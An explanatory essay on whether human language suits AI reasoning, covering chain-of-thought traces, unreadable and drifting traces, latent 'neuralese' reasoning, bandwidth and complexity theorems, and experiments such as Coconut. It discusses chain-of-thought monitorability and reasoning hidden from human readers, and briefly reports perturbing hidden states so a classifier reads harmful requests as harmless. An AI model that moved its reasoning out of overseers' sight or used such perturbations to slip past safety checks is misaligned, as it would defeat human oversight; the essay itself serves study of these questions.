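# Is Human Language an Efficient Medium for AI Reasoning? Chain of Thought and Unreadable Reasoning Traces

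## How models reason in text, and what "efficient" can mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. It may write down the partial products of a multiplication, or pages of plans, tests and second thoughts while fixing a broken program. Researchers call this working the chain of thought, or the trace. Hashim (2026) attributes most of the past two years' advances in AI reasoning to this technique in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in May 2026 one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt.

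Most reasoning traces look like English because models learn from human-written text, much of it in English. But some traces contain words that make no sense in context, switch language mid-sentence, or turn into gibberish, and the model then produces a fluent and often correct answer. A popular explanation is that human language is poorly suited to machine reasoning, and that models move to a better medium during training. Whether that is right depends on what a model uses its own text for, and on which of at least four meanings of "efficient" is intended. A trace is "readable" here if a competent human can follow the reasoning from the text alone.

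### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a new token, the model runs its network once through all its layers, which is called a forward pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the steps for the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The network first turns every token so far into a list of numbers. Each layer then computes a new list for every position from the previous layer's lists, using the list at that position and, through a mechanism called attention, the lists at earlier positions. These lists are called hidden states because they are not visible outside the model (Quanta Magazine, 2025). After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a choice of token. The model adds that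 token to the text and runs again, until it produces a token that marks the end.

In this arrangement, information moves only upward through the layers. A layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier words, but nothing from the layers above. In one pass, a computation can therefore go through only as many successive stages as the network has layers. Its result can return to the first layer only as a token, which the next pass reads as input. Later passes can also use the hidden states of earlier ones, which hold far more information than a token. But a result from layer 30 is available only to layer 31 and above, so using it does not let the computation start again from the first layer.

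### What a fixed stack of layers cannot do

Suppose a ball starts under one of five cups, and the task is to work out where it ends up from a list of a thousand swaps. A person would follow the swaps one by one. A network that processes the whole list at once can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on. That takes about ten rounds for a thousand swaps and twenty for a million. Longer lists keep needing more rounds, but the network has a fixed number of layers.

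Complexity theory makes this point more precise. Under its standard assumptions, Merrill and Sabharwal report, a transformer that answers immediately cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a device that updates its state with each symbol it reads, as the cup-watcher does with each swap. It also cannot tell in general whether a network of one-way links connects two points. How much written steps help depends on their number. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can simulate any finite-state machine. With a polynomial number of steps (some fixed power of the input's length), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, though Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably be intractable.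 These results describe what a slightly idealised transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may or may not find.

The gain also appears in experiments. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports that written steps dramatically raised accuracy on tasks such as composing permutations (the cup problem in mathematical form) and repeated squaring, especially in networks with few layers. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) gives a rule of thumb for how many steps are needed. If a task has D stages that must be done in order and the network has L layers, about D/L extra tokens should be enough, because each token stores the work so far and the next pass adds L more stages. A task with 100 stages would therefore take a 20-layer network about five tokens. These tokens are dense lists of numbers, which store much more than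 a written word chosen from a fixed vocabulary, so a model that reasons in words may need many more of them.

In an ordinary transformer, any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. This is why people compare the text to scratch paper, and why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls it working memory.

A written token can carry a result back to the network's first layer, and it also gives the model another position at which to compute. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) shows that on some problems a transformer can use filler tokens, such as rows of dots, for real computation, so meaningless text can accompany useful work. Identical dots bring no intermediate result back to the first layer, so they let the model do more computation in parallel but don't let it extend a chain of sequential steps.

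### Training that scores only the answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, including many worked solutions written by people. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes whatever the model wrote in the successful ones more likely.

An outcome-only reward depends on the final result, not on how the trace is worded. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines it as a reward that depends only on the last token the model writes. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give one point if the submitted answer matches the correct one and nothing otherwise. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes the rewards in prominent published recipes as mainly outcome based. One example it gives is DeepSeek-R1-Zero,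 an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model was rewarded for correct answers and the right output format, but not directly for what the trace contained.

A pure outcome reward scores only the final answer, so if the answer is the same, it doesn't matter whether the trace is clear English or babble, or whether it runs to fifty tokens or five thousand. Developers who want short traces have to add a length penalty, which deducts from the reward for longer traces, or set a token limit, which penalizes length only when the model runs out of tokens.

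### Four meanings of "efficient"

Researchers often criticize language as inefficient. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (2025), a survey, attributes "computational inefficiency" to the reliance on natural language. Another survey, *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), lists lower generation cost, faster output and "better alignment with internal computation" as advantages of reasoning without text. These are different advantages, and four measures help distinguish them.

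Information per token is the amount of intermediate work that one token passes on. Tokens per correct answer is the total length of a model's traces divided by the number of answers it gets right, so a terse model that often fails scores badly on this measure. The computing and time a model uses depend on how many passes it runs and how much work each pass involves. Ease of learning from human text is how far the model can build on what it learned in pretraining, and how much it has to discover by trial and error.

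To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write "First, 47 times 30 is 1,410. Next, 47 times 6 is 282. Adding these gives 1,692." Or it might write only "1410+282=1692". Suppose the sentences take thirty tokens and the shorthand takes ten. The shorthand gives the same results in a third of the tokens, so it carries more information per token. But the sentences give the model twenty more forward passes, and they state each pair of factors just before the model has to write their product. If a weak model got 90 percent of such problems right in sentences and 25 percent in shorthand (these numbers are made up), it would use about 33 tokens per correct answer in sentences and 40 in shorthand.

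If the model skips the working and writes only "1692", which is two tokens, but loops through its layers twenty times for each token, it makes forty runs through the layers, compared with thirty for the full sentences. This version uses the most computation even though its text is the shortest.

A code could also use a single symbol for "1,410 and 282". This would be very dense, but two-digit multiplication alone would need thousands of such symbols, no human text explains any of them, and the model would have to discover each one by chance during training. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, raises a related doubt in a reply to a reader. English already distinguishes a robust plan from a reasonable or clear one, so it is unclear why a model would build a new code on top of those words instead of using their existing meanings.

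### Five kinds of unreadable trace

Here is the same multiplication spoiled in five ways, all invented.

- Clipped shorthand drops the grammar and the connecting words: "47·36: 1410, +282, 1692 ok."
- Mixed languages: "47 mal 30 ist 1410, 再加 282, so 1692."
- Ordinary words with changed meanings: "Orchard 1410, orchard 282, shut the gate, 1692." Here "orchard" has come to mean a partial product and "shut the gate" means addition. A gradual change of this sort is semantic drift, whether or not the new use is any more efficient.
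- Repetitive loops: "1410 and 282 and 282 and 282 and 282 and 282."
- Random strings: "1410 vq}} ardle;; 282 __tso kk 1692."

Real traces blend these. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, for instance, reports nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters mixed together.

The five kinds of unreadable text differ greatly in how efficient they might be. Shorthand appears to save tokens, and someone who knows the subject can often still follow it. Mixed languages are a problem only for a reader who doesn't know one of them. A loop uses tokens while each repetition adds almost nothing, so if it helps at all, it probably helps as the dots do, by giving the model more positions to compute at. Changed meanings may save space or may just be habit. Nobody can tell by looking at a random string whether it is a dense code or noise.

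### Reasoning that leaves no text

All five kinds produce text, whereas latent reasoning is multi-step computation that stays in the hidden states and is never put into words. Every forward pass includes a little of it, and developers can increase the amount. One method is recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times within one pass, so that the model computes more before it writes a token. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method's use in part of Astra, where it is attractive because it lowers computing costs. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stays legible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Hashim reasons that at this depth,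 Astra still has to write down much of its thinking.

"Neuralese" loosely means machine reasoning that humans cannot read. In its narrower, more useful sense, the model passes hidden states from one round to the next, where an ordinary model would pass a token. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy for AI safety researchers, uses the word only in this narrower sense and classes compressed sentences, mixed languages, jargon and invented languages as "linguistic drift". It was written because people kept talking past each other, some thinking of streams of numbers and others of an alien language made of tokens.

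The distinction between latent reasoning and unreadable text matters because the two can vary separately. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written trace when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help. Such a model may need to write less, and what it does write may be plain English. Another model may write pages of unreadable text with no more latent reasoning than before. So evidence that hidden states are a better medium for reasoning than words does not establish what the unreadable text is.

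### The inference under test

Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, makes the popular argument in full. English is "full of redundancy and ambiguity that waste tokens", a reader's ability to follow the trace has no effect on whether the answer is right, and so the pressure runs towards whatever representation suits the model best. Set out in steps:

1. Human language is an inefficient medium for a model's reasoning.
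2. Outcome-only reward does nothing to keep the trace in human language.
3. So models leave human language for something more efficient, and the unreadable text is the result.

The two premises are not enough to establish the conclusion, which 1a3orn labels "new better language". A training method can permit a change of wording without causing one. Sullivan and Koller make this point about outcome-only reward, and they cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from. The argument also needs some way for training to find the better language and reward its use. Andresen's candidate is that tokens cost money and take time, so training reinforces shorter paths. This may well happen with a length penalty, but a model can also shorten its trace by doing more reasoning in each forward pass, and then the remaining text doesn't have to be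 odd.

1a3orn lists five rival explanations. One is the spandrel, a habit that training reinforces because it accompanied success, even though it did nothing to cause that success. Another is a random drift away from ordinary usage, like the speech of islanders cut off for centuries.

Calculations of how much a token can carry, experiments that replace words with hidden states, and experiments that shorten or scramble a trace all bear on whether language is inefficient. The shortening and scrambling experiments also indicate how much of the reasoning depends on the wording. The mechanics of reward bear on whether training protects human language. Collections of strange traces show that models sometimes depart from it, but little about why. Establishing that they departed for something better takes stronger evidence, such as how accuracy changes when the odd text is deleted, or whether that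 text accomplishes more in fewer tokens. Attempts to keep traces readable also test this claim. As 1a3orn points out, penalising odd wording should not reduce performance if that wording is only random drift.

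## Theoretical arguments about the limits of words

The simplest argument against reasoning in words is about bandwidth. Each forward pass produces a large hidden state, which the model reduces to a single token. DeepSeek has published the dimensions of its open model DeepSeek-V3, so the information loss is easy to calculate.

### The bandwidth calculation

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each hidden state in the model is a list of 7,168 numbers. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives the vocabulary size as 129,280 tokens. Picking one token takes about 17 yes-or-no choices (log₂ 129,280 ≈ 17), so a token carries at most 17 bits. If each number in the hidden state takes up 16 bits, the whole state takes up 7,168 × 16 = 114,688 bits, about 6,750 times as many as a token carries.

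Ordinary text falls well short of even 17 bits per token because much of it is predictable. DeepSeek-V3's base model needed 0.548 bits per byte to encode a standard collection of test text. English tokens usually cover four or five bytes, so a token of ordinary text carries roughly two and a half bits of information that the model could not predict.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* that putting reasoning into words inevitably loses information. They argue that a trace of N tokens from a vocabulary of size |V| can convey at most N × log₂|V| bits about the reasoning behind it, and that the constraints of grammar and meaning lower the real figure.

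### What the calculation leaves out

The comparison is not decisive, because a pass leaves behind more than its token. As DeepSeek-V3 processes a token, each layer also stores a compressed record of 576 numbers, which the same layer can read at every later position. Over 61 layers this comes to 35,136 numbers per token, nearly five times the size of one hidden state, so later passes receive far more than 17 bits.

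However, later passes can't use all the stored results early enough, because each result is available only above the layer that produced it. In DeepSeek-V3, later passes can use a result from layer 40 in the 21 layers above it, but a result from layer 60 in only one. The final layer's output isn't stored, and only the token chosen from it is passed on. The 17-bit limit therefore applies to results that are produced near the top of the network but needed near the bottom for the next stage of reasoning.

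How much this matters depends on how much information has to get back to the bottom. In the cup problem, the ball is in one of five positions, which is 2.3 bits. The partial product in 47 × 36 is a number below 10,000, which is about 13 bits. Such problems can be very long, but each step passes on so little that a token or two can easily hold it. When each step produces fifty open possibilities and the next step needs all of them, the information is much harder to fit into a few tokens.

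The figure of 114,688 bits is also too high because it measures storage, and many of those bits may be noise that no later layer can use. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the 16 bits per number with B_eff, the number of *reliable* bits per number. A hidden state of width d then carries at most d × B_eff bits. The comparison with a token doesn't require a precise value for B_eff, because DeepSeek-V3's hidden state would match a token's 17 bits with only one reliable bit for every 420 numbers. But d × B_eff is an upper limit, and Chen and colleagues warn that the extra room may fill up with noise or with spurious correlations unrelated to valid reasoning.

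### What a model can compute by writing

Each token can hold only a little information, but given enough tokens, this limit rules out surprisingly few computations. The proofs behind Merrill and Sabharwal's results on written steps show how little information each token needs to hold.

To simulate a finite-state machine, the transformer reads the whole input and then writes one token per input symbol, naming the machine's current state. At each step, the last token written supplies the current state, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the network looks up the next state. An input of n symbols takes n + 1 written tokens, the last of which indicates whether the machine accepts the input.

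A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is harder to imitate, because it reads and writes on a tape that may be too long to copy out at every step. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes one token per machine step, recording only the changes: the machine's new state, the symbols it has just written and the direction it moves. To read the tape at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up all the recorded moves to work out that position, then uses attention to find the most recent token that records a symbol written there.

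If CoT(t) stands for the problems that a transformer can solve by writing t tokens, and n is the length of the input, the results include:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

The left half means that a model can use t tokens to do anything a Turing machine does in t steps. The right half means that it can't use t tokens to solve a problem that needs much more than t cells of memory, because the trace is the only part of the model's memory that grows as it works.

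The constructions assume attention that divides its weight evenly among the positions it selects, numbers whose precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and a slightly generalised version of one standard component. They also use a purpose-made alphabet with symbols for machine states and tape edits. The proofs don't depend on English and would work equally well for a private code, so they support writing things down but not using any particular language to do it.

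They also leave open how few tokens would be enough. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens an idealised language model needs. If you split the text at any point, this model can use only a fixed number of bits of information about the earlier part, plus a fixed number of individual tokens it looks up there, to produce each token in the later part. These limits stay the same however long the input is.

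Under this assumption, three tasks need a number of tokens at least proportional to the size of the input. They are deciding whether a string contains more ones than zeros, checking whether any two numbers in a list combine with the last one to give a multiple of some chosen number, and deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another (graph reachability). For each task, Tomlinson and colleagues construct pairs of inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step of a short trace. The model therefore gives both inputs the same answer and gets one wrong. In their tests, the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote grew roughly in line with input size on all three tasks, and performance fell substantially when they cut the reasoning budget too far.

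The lower bound holds for any trace whose vocabulary grows no faster than the set of symbols in the input. So on these tasks an invented written language could shorten traces by a constant factor, but it could not stop them from growing with the problem. Tomlinson and colleagues think there is room for such savings, since the models they tested often wrote many more tokens than the bound requires.

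The result depends on the assumption of fixed bandwidth. Merrill and Sabharwal's idealised transformer can average over all positions precisely enough to compare the number of ones with the number of zeros in a single pass, without writing anything. On these tasks, the observed token counts suggest that Tomlinson and colleagues' idealisation is closer to a real network.

### Several paths in one hidden state

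A narrow channel should hinder search the most. Suppose a network has one-way links A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and E→F, and a separate link G→H, and the task is to decide whether A leads to F or to H. A written search has to name one place at a time, so it might go from A to B to D, find a dead end, return to A, and then go through C and E to F.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, analyse a model that feeds its final hidden state straight back in as the next input and never picks a token until it answers. They prove that a transformer with only two layers can then follow every branch at once. In their construction, each place v has its own vector u_v, at right angles to all the others. If V_c is the set of places within c steps of the start, the hidden state after c steps is

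t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of u_v over every v in V_c)

This is an equal mixture, or superposition, of all the places reached so far. It begins as A alone. After one step it contains A, B and C. After two it also contains D and E, and after three it contains F as well.

At each step, the first layer copies the start and end of every link in the question onto a marker for that link. In the second layer, the current mixture attends strongly to each link whose start it already contains, and adds that link's end. The last part of this layer removes places with very small weights and makes the remaining weights equal again. After the search, the model checks which of the two candidate destinations is in the mixture.

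One fixed set of weights handles every network up to a chosen maximum size, and the number of steps only has to exceed the network's diameter D, the longest distance between two places in it. But the hidden state must be wide, because it needs a separate direction for every token in the vocabulary, and the construction sets aside three copies of that space. A state as wide as DeepSeek-V3's would have room for fewer than 2,400 places, though Zhu and colleagues note that a more compact arrangement is possible. It makes sense that the state has to be wide, since recording which of n places have been reached takes up to n bits, while naming one place takes log₂ n.

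Zhu and colleagues compare their D steps with order n² written steps, the best result then known for text. This comparison probably overstates the advantage, because the n² figure came from one particular construction and nobody had proved that text needs that many steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies idealised transformers in which each attention head looks at a single position. It shows that, for a network with m links and n places, a model can write out a breadth-first search, which visits nearer places before farther ones, in order m × log n tokens. It also proves that some networks require that many. Tomlinson and colleagues give a minimum of order m.

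Take a tree that branches in two at every point for ten levels. It has 2,047 places and 2,046 links. Leaving out constant factors, the counts are:

| Method | Steps grow with | Steps for this tree |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state search (Zhu and colleagues) | D | 10 |
| Least possible for text (Tomlinson and colleagues) | m | 2,046 |
| Written breadth-first search (*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*) | m × log₂ n | about 22,500 |
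| Text construction used for comparison (Merrill and Sabharwal) | n² | about 4.2 million |

The advantage on this tree is roughly 200-fold to 2,000-fold. The original comparison gave 400,000-fold only because its baseline was wasteful. The rows rest on different idealisations, so even the smaller figures are rough. They are also worst cases, because a model that is good at choosing where to go next might write down only the ten right places.

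Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model to see whether it would find this solution. On problems that took three or four steps, their two-layer model with hidden-state reasoning was almost always right. A text-writing model of the same size got about 75 percent right, and one with twelve layers got 83 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The trained hidden states resembled mixtures of reachable places, with extra weight on the newest ones.

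Text works better for other problems. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, show that looped transformers, which use recurrent depth, are efficient at calculations with a definite answer and many parts that can run in parallel. Written reasoning with randomly sampled tokens does better at approximate inference on problems that break down into smaller versions of themselves. Random sampling, which is a loss under the bandwidth argument, is useful for these problems. Steps also differ in how much compute they take. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a looped transformer as recomputing the hidden states of the entire sequence on every round, so a few rounds can still take a lot of compute.

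### How discrete symbols stop errors from spreading

When a model picks a token, it discards information, some of which is error. Similarly, repeated copying degrades a cassette recording but not a text file, because each copy of the file restores every letter to one of a fixed set.

Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) turn this into a pair of theorems in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*. If noise disturbs the model's scores for the possible next tokens at every step, but never enough to change which token scores highest, the model writes exactly what it would have written without the noise, so the probability of a different final token is zero. This follows almost immediately from the assumption, but it shows that the noise doesn't accumulate because each new step starts from a token that carries none of it.

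In latent reasoning, the disturbed hidden state itself goes into the next step. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch a small difference, and let every step add independent noise of variance σ² to each of the d numbers in the state. After M steps, the average squared error is at most

(1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²) × dσ²

Zou and colleagues print this as an equality, but their proof establishes only an upper limit, so errors can grow this fast but don't have to. The limit depends heavily on L. If L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 5.3 times the noise from a single step, however long the reasoning is. If L is 1.1, the limit is about ten times that noise after six steps and about 66,000 times after fifty. Latent reasoning is therefore fragile over long chains if the trained network tends to magnify small differences, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

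Text is also vulnerable to noise. If the noise is large enough to change which token the model picks, the model continues from the wrong token. Zou and colleagues show that when a model gives its top token a probability of p, that token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by at least log(p/(1 − p)). That minimum is 4.6 at 99 percent but only 0.4 at 60 percent, so an uncertain model has little protection. Reasoning models also often sample tokens instead of always taking the top one. And because later passes use stored hidden states as well as tokens, choosing a new token doesn't completely remove earlier noise.

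Zou and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. As they increased the noise, accuracy with written reasoning held steady and then dropped sharply, while accuracy with latent reasoning declined from the start. But the test mostly illustrates the assumption, because they added the noise in different places. For written reasoning, they added it just before the model chose each token, and that choice can remove it. For latent reasoning, they added it to the state that the model carried forward.

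They also argue that the commitment that protects a calculation is bad for search. They measure exploration by how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over all the valid next steps, and claim that the minimum distance increases with the model's certainty. Their formula for this minimum is wrong in some cases. With 100 options, of which the most likely has a probability of one half, it gives 1.61, but the distance can be as low as 0.64. Swapping the two distributions would make the formula correct. The qualitative point still holds, since a model that is nearly sure of one option has little probability left for the rest.

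Their companion theorem, that latent reasoning always keeps exploring, has more serious problems. The proof assumes that if no option has nearly all the probability, every option has a reasonable share. This can fail with three options, because a model could split its probability between two and ignore the third. An even spread is also an odd goal for a search, because a good search tries the promising options first.

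### Learning to use the medium

A medium that is excellent in principle can still be very hard to learn. Training data for written reasoning contains a correct next token at every position, so training can give the model the correct preceding text and check its predictions at all positions at once. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) points out that hidden states have no such fixed reference points. Training often has to run the latent steps one after another, and the states are difficult to supervise or correct. The paper proposes turning them into discrete latent tokens, which restore the reference points without being words, so the advantages of discreteness are not unique to human language.

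Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to solve school mathematics problems using a series of latent steps, checking only its final answers. It reached 18.3 percent accuracy, no better than the 18.7 percent of a model that answered immediately, while a model trained on written solutions reached 43.1 percent. The training signal was concentrated on the first latent step and was much weaker at the later ones, so the later steps never learned to perform their part of the computation.

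The results improved when human-readable solutions guided the training. Chen and colleagues replaced the written steps with latent ones in stages, and required a separate decoder to recover each written step from the corresponding hidden states. Accuracy rose to 39.1 percent, still slightly below that of written reasoning. The model therefore learned to use latent steps with the help of written ones, the supposedly inferior medium. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and it was trained in the ordinary way on known answers, where the training signal passes back through every step. Reasoning models are produced by trial-and-error reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about what large models would do.

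Zou and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why such a curriculum is needed. If a model trained without one learns by imitating hidden states that lead to the right answer less often than an expert's would, no amount of data will bring it up to the expert's level. This is plausible, but the result depends largely on the assumption that the model keeps imitating the same bad states. The theorem would not apply to a training method that improved the states as it went along.

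Another argument for human language in particular is that models already have extensive training in it. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens before it learned any special reasoning habits. By then a model has seen many examples of what comes after "suppose, for contradiction" and what people do when a calculation comes out wrong. A model learning to reason in a new code, whether of symbols or hidden states, has no such examples in that code to draw on. No theorem establishes how large this advantage is, or how much further training would overcome it.

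### How much room human language has left

Human language also changes to suit the work. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi wrote algebra in sentences, such as one saying that a square and ten of its roots make thirty-nine. We write x² + 10x = 39. The notation is much shorter and easier to calculate with, but it didn't replace language. People explain the symbols in ordinary words and use them within sentences, and models' training data contains a great deal of this writing. Technical prose also conveys a lot in few words to readers who know the subject. A model under pressure to be brief can therefore use many existing forms of concise human writing before it needs new ones.

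The earlier figures give a rough idea of how much a wholly new written code could shorten a trace. Ordinary text uses about two and a half of the 17 bits available per token, so an ideal code that packed the same content into the same vocabulary would make the trace about a seventh as long. A model could shorten the trace beyond that limit by leaving out content it doesn't need, but it can do this in plain English too.

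The practical limit is probably much lower. In a perfectly packed code, every token is equally likely, so nothing in the text would help the model notice an error. A trace with fewer tokens also gives the model fewer forward passes to compute with. We can't tell from theory whether the shorthand in real traces saves any tokens at all, so we have to count them.

### The comparison with human thought

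People sometimes cite brain research to argue against reasoning in words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that human reasoning doesn't depend on language. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and play chess. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that process language show little activity during many such tasks. The paper also argues that human languages have the features expected of a code that evolved for efficient communication.

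This is good evidence that complex thought is possible without words, and it undermines the idea that reasoning is language. But it doesn't carry over directly to transformers. Activity in the brain loops back on itself, so a person can hold a result in mind and build on it without putting it into words. An ordinary transformer has no such loop, so it has to write down intermediate results to get through a long chain of steps.

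The claim about communication could even support using words. A trace is a message from earlier passes to later ones, so a code that is good for sending messages might suit it. But human languages evolved for human speakers and listeners, so this too is only an analogy.

### Which kind of efficiency

A hidden state has the capacity to carry far more information than a token of text. This doesn't support the use of strange text, however, because nonsense words and ordinary words come from the same list of 129,280 tokens, which limits both to about 17 bits per token.

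In theory, a better written language could reduce the number of tokens per correct answer, but only by a limited amount. The minimum lengths apply to every code, and the sevenfold estimate assumes a perfect one. None of the theorems covers how often a real model would answer correctly while using such a code.

The argument that hidden states save computation and time is strongest for broad searches, where a few passes could replace thousands. For a long chain of narrow steps, such as the cup problem, replacing each token with a hidden state saves nothing unless the model also completes more of the chain in each pass. The arguments and the small experiments both suggest that reasoning in text is easier to learn, and pretraining gives human text a head start over any new code.

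## Experiments that move reasoning out of words

Once an ordinary transformer has chosen a token, it discards its final hidden state, and later passes cannot use it. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues published Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that feeds this state back into the model. Other researchers have since replaced written steps with hidden states or invented symbols, and OpenAI has reportedly built a related technique into a commercial model. These experiments give the most direct evidence of what a model loses by reasoning in words.

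### Feeding a hidden state back in

Coconut feeds the list of numbers from the model's last layer back in as the input at the next position, in place of the usual list for a word. The model does this a fixed number of times between two special markers, then returns to writing words.

A pretrained model has never received hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. For 47 × 36, the model would first train on the full written solution. In the next stage, a hidden state would replace "First, 47 times 30 is 1,410", and the model would have to write the rest. Another would then replace the second sentence, and so on until only hidden states stood between the question and the answer. Training scores only the remaining words, so a hidden state can hold anything that makes those words easier to predict. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes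 the training for logic problems, in which each stage added one hidden state, up to six, and all the stages together took 50 passes through the training data.

Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require searching through a network of made-up facts, the model got 97.0 percent right with hidden states and 77.5 percent with written steps. On ProntoQA, where the deductions are more straightforward, both versions were almost perfect. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the model did worse with hidden states, getting 34.1 percent right compared with 42.9 percent with written steps. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments and came within about one percentage point of every score. These results fit the theory that hidden states help most with broad searches and least with narrow chains of calculation.

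Coconut has done badly in larger models. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* reports results on the same kind of school problems for Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters. The model got 83.1 percent right when trained to write out its steps and 27.4 percent when trained to answer immediately. With Coconut's six hidden states it got 16.9 percent, which is worse than without any reasoning. These figures come from the developers of rival methods, who had little reason to work hard to improve Coconut's results.

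### Whether the hidden states do the reasoning

A model could also produce a series of hidden states and then answer correctly without using them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to produce five hidden states before answering, then swapped the states between questions. If the states contained the reasoning, a model given the states from another question should often answer incorrectly.

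On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, swapping the hidden states made almost no difference. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 60.9 percent before the swap and 61.0 percent after. When Zhang and colleagues swapped written traces instead, its accuracy fell from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. Falcon 3 7B lost about 3 points when they swapped its hidden states and 47 when they swapped its written traces.

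They also tried to steer the models. They trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from a model's hidden states, then used it to find the smallest change to those states that would make a harmful request look harmless. For Llama 3, this change altered the response as intended in 50 percent of cases when made at the positions of a written trace, but in only 5 percent when made to Coconut's hidden states. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 12 percent and 10 percent.

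These tests show that a model can produce Coconut's hidden states without depending on them, but not that this is always the case. The four models had learned to use hidden states on ProntoQA's logic problems, whereas the swap test used exam questions, many of which depend on recalling facts. A model might ignore its hidden states on the exam questions and still need them for a search. Experimenters also have far fewer positions to alter in five hidden states than in a full written trace.

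Zhang and colleagues also planted misleading patterns in the training data to test whether Coconut-trained models would rely on them. In one experiment, they made option C correct 75 percent of the time. After training, about 70 percent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30 percent for a model trained on the original data. In another, they added a passage related to the correct answer before each question. The trained model scored nearly 100 percent when the passage favoured the right answer, 13 percent with no passage, and almost zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer.

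Zhang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts may account for some of Coconut's gains. The experiments show only that models trained this way can learn a shortcut planted in their training data. A model that reasoned in words might have learned it too, although errors caused by the passage rose from 20 percent after the first round of training, which used only written steps, to nearly 100 percent after the second, which introduced hidden states. But the second round also trained the model again on the same misleading data, so either change could have caused the rise.

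### New symbols in place of words

Hidden states are hard to train partly because nothing specifies what each one should be. Two methods from 2026 avoid this problem by adding new symbols to the model's vocabulary. The model writes these symbols one at a time, like words.

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought. It gives models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 64 new symbols, which mean nothing at first because they start with random values. Before answering a question, a model writes up to 128 of these symbols, and a restriction on its output prevents it from using ordinary words until it has finished writing them.

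The models learned to use the symbols in three rounds of two steps each. In the first step, the model reads a question, a written solution, a row of symbols and the answer. It can consult the written solution while processing the symbols but not while predicting the answer, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the hidden states at the symbols' positions. In the second step, Ramji and colleagues remove the written solution and train the model to produce symbols from the question alone. After the three rounds, reinforcement learning makes the symbol sequences that precede good answers more likely, and another language model judges the answers.

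On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8 percent after this training and averaged 144 tokens, including the answer. The same model, trained to reason in words, scored 92.6 percent with 1,671 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 50.5 percent with 174 tokens and 51.5 percent with 1,382.

On the harder AIME mathematics exam, however, the symbol-writing model used 3,438 tokens per question, even though its symbolic trace was limited to 128. More than 3,300 of those tokens must have been ordinary text in the answer, so the model presumably did most of its working in words. It scored 24.4 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for the version trained on words and 23.3 percent for the original model. The exam has only 30 questions, so the three scores differ by less than one question.

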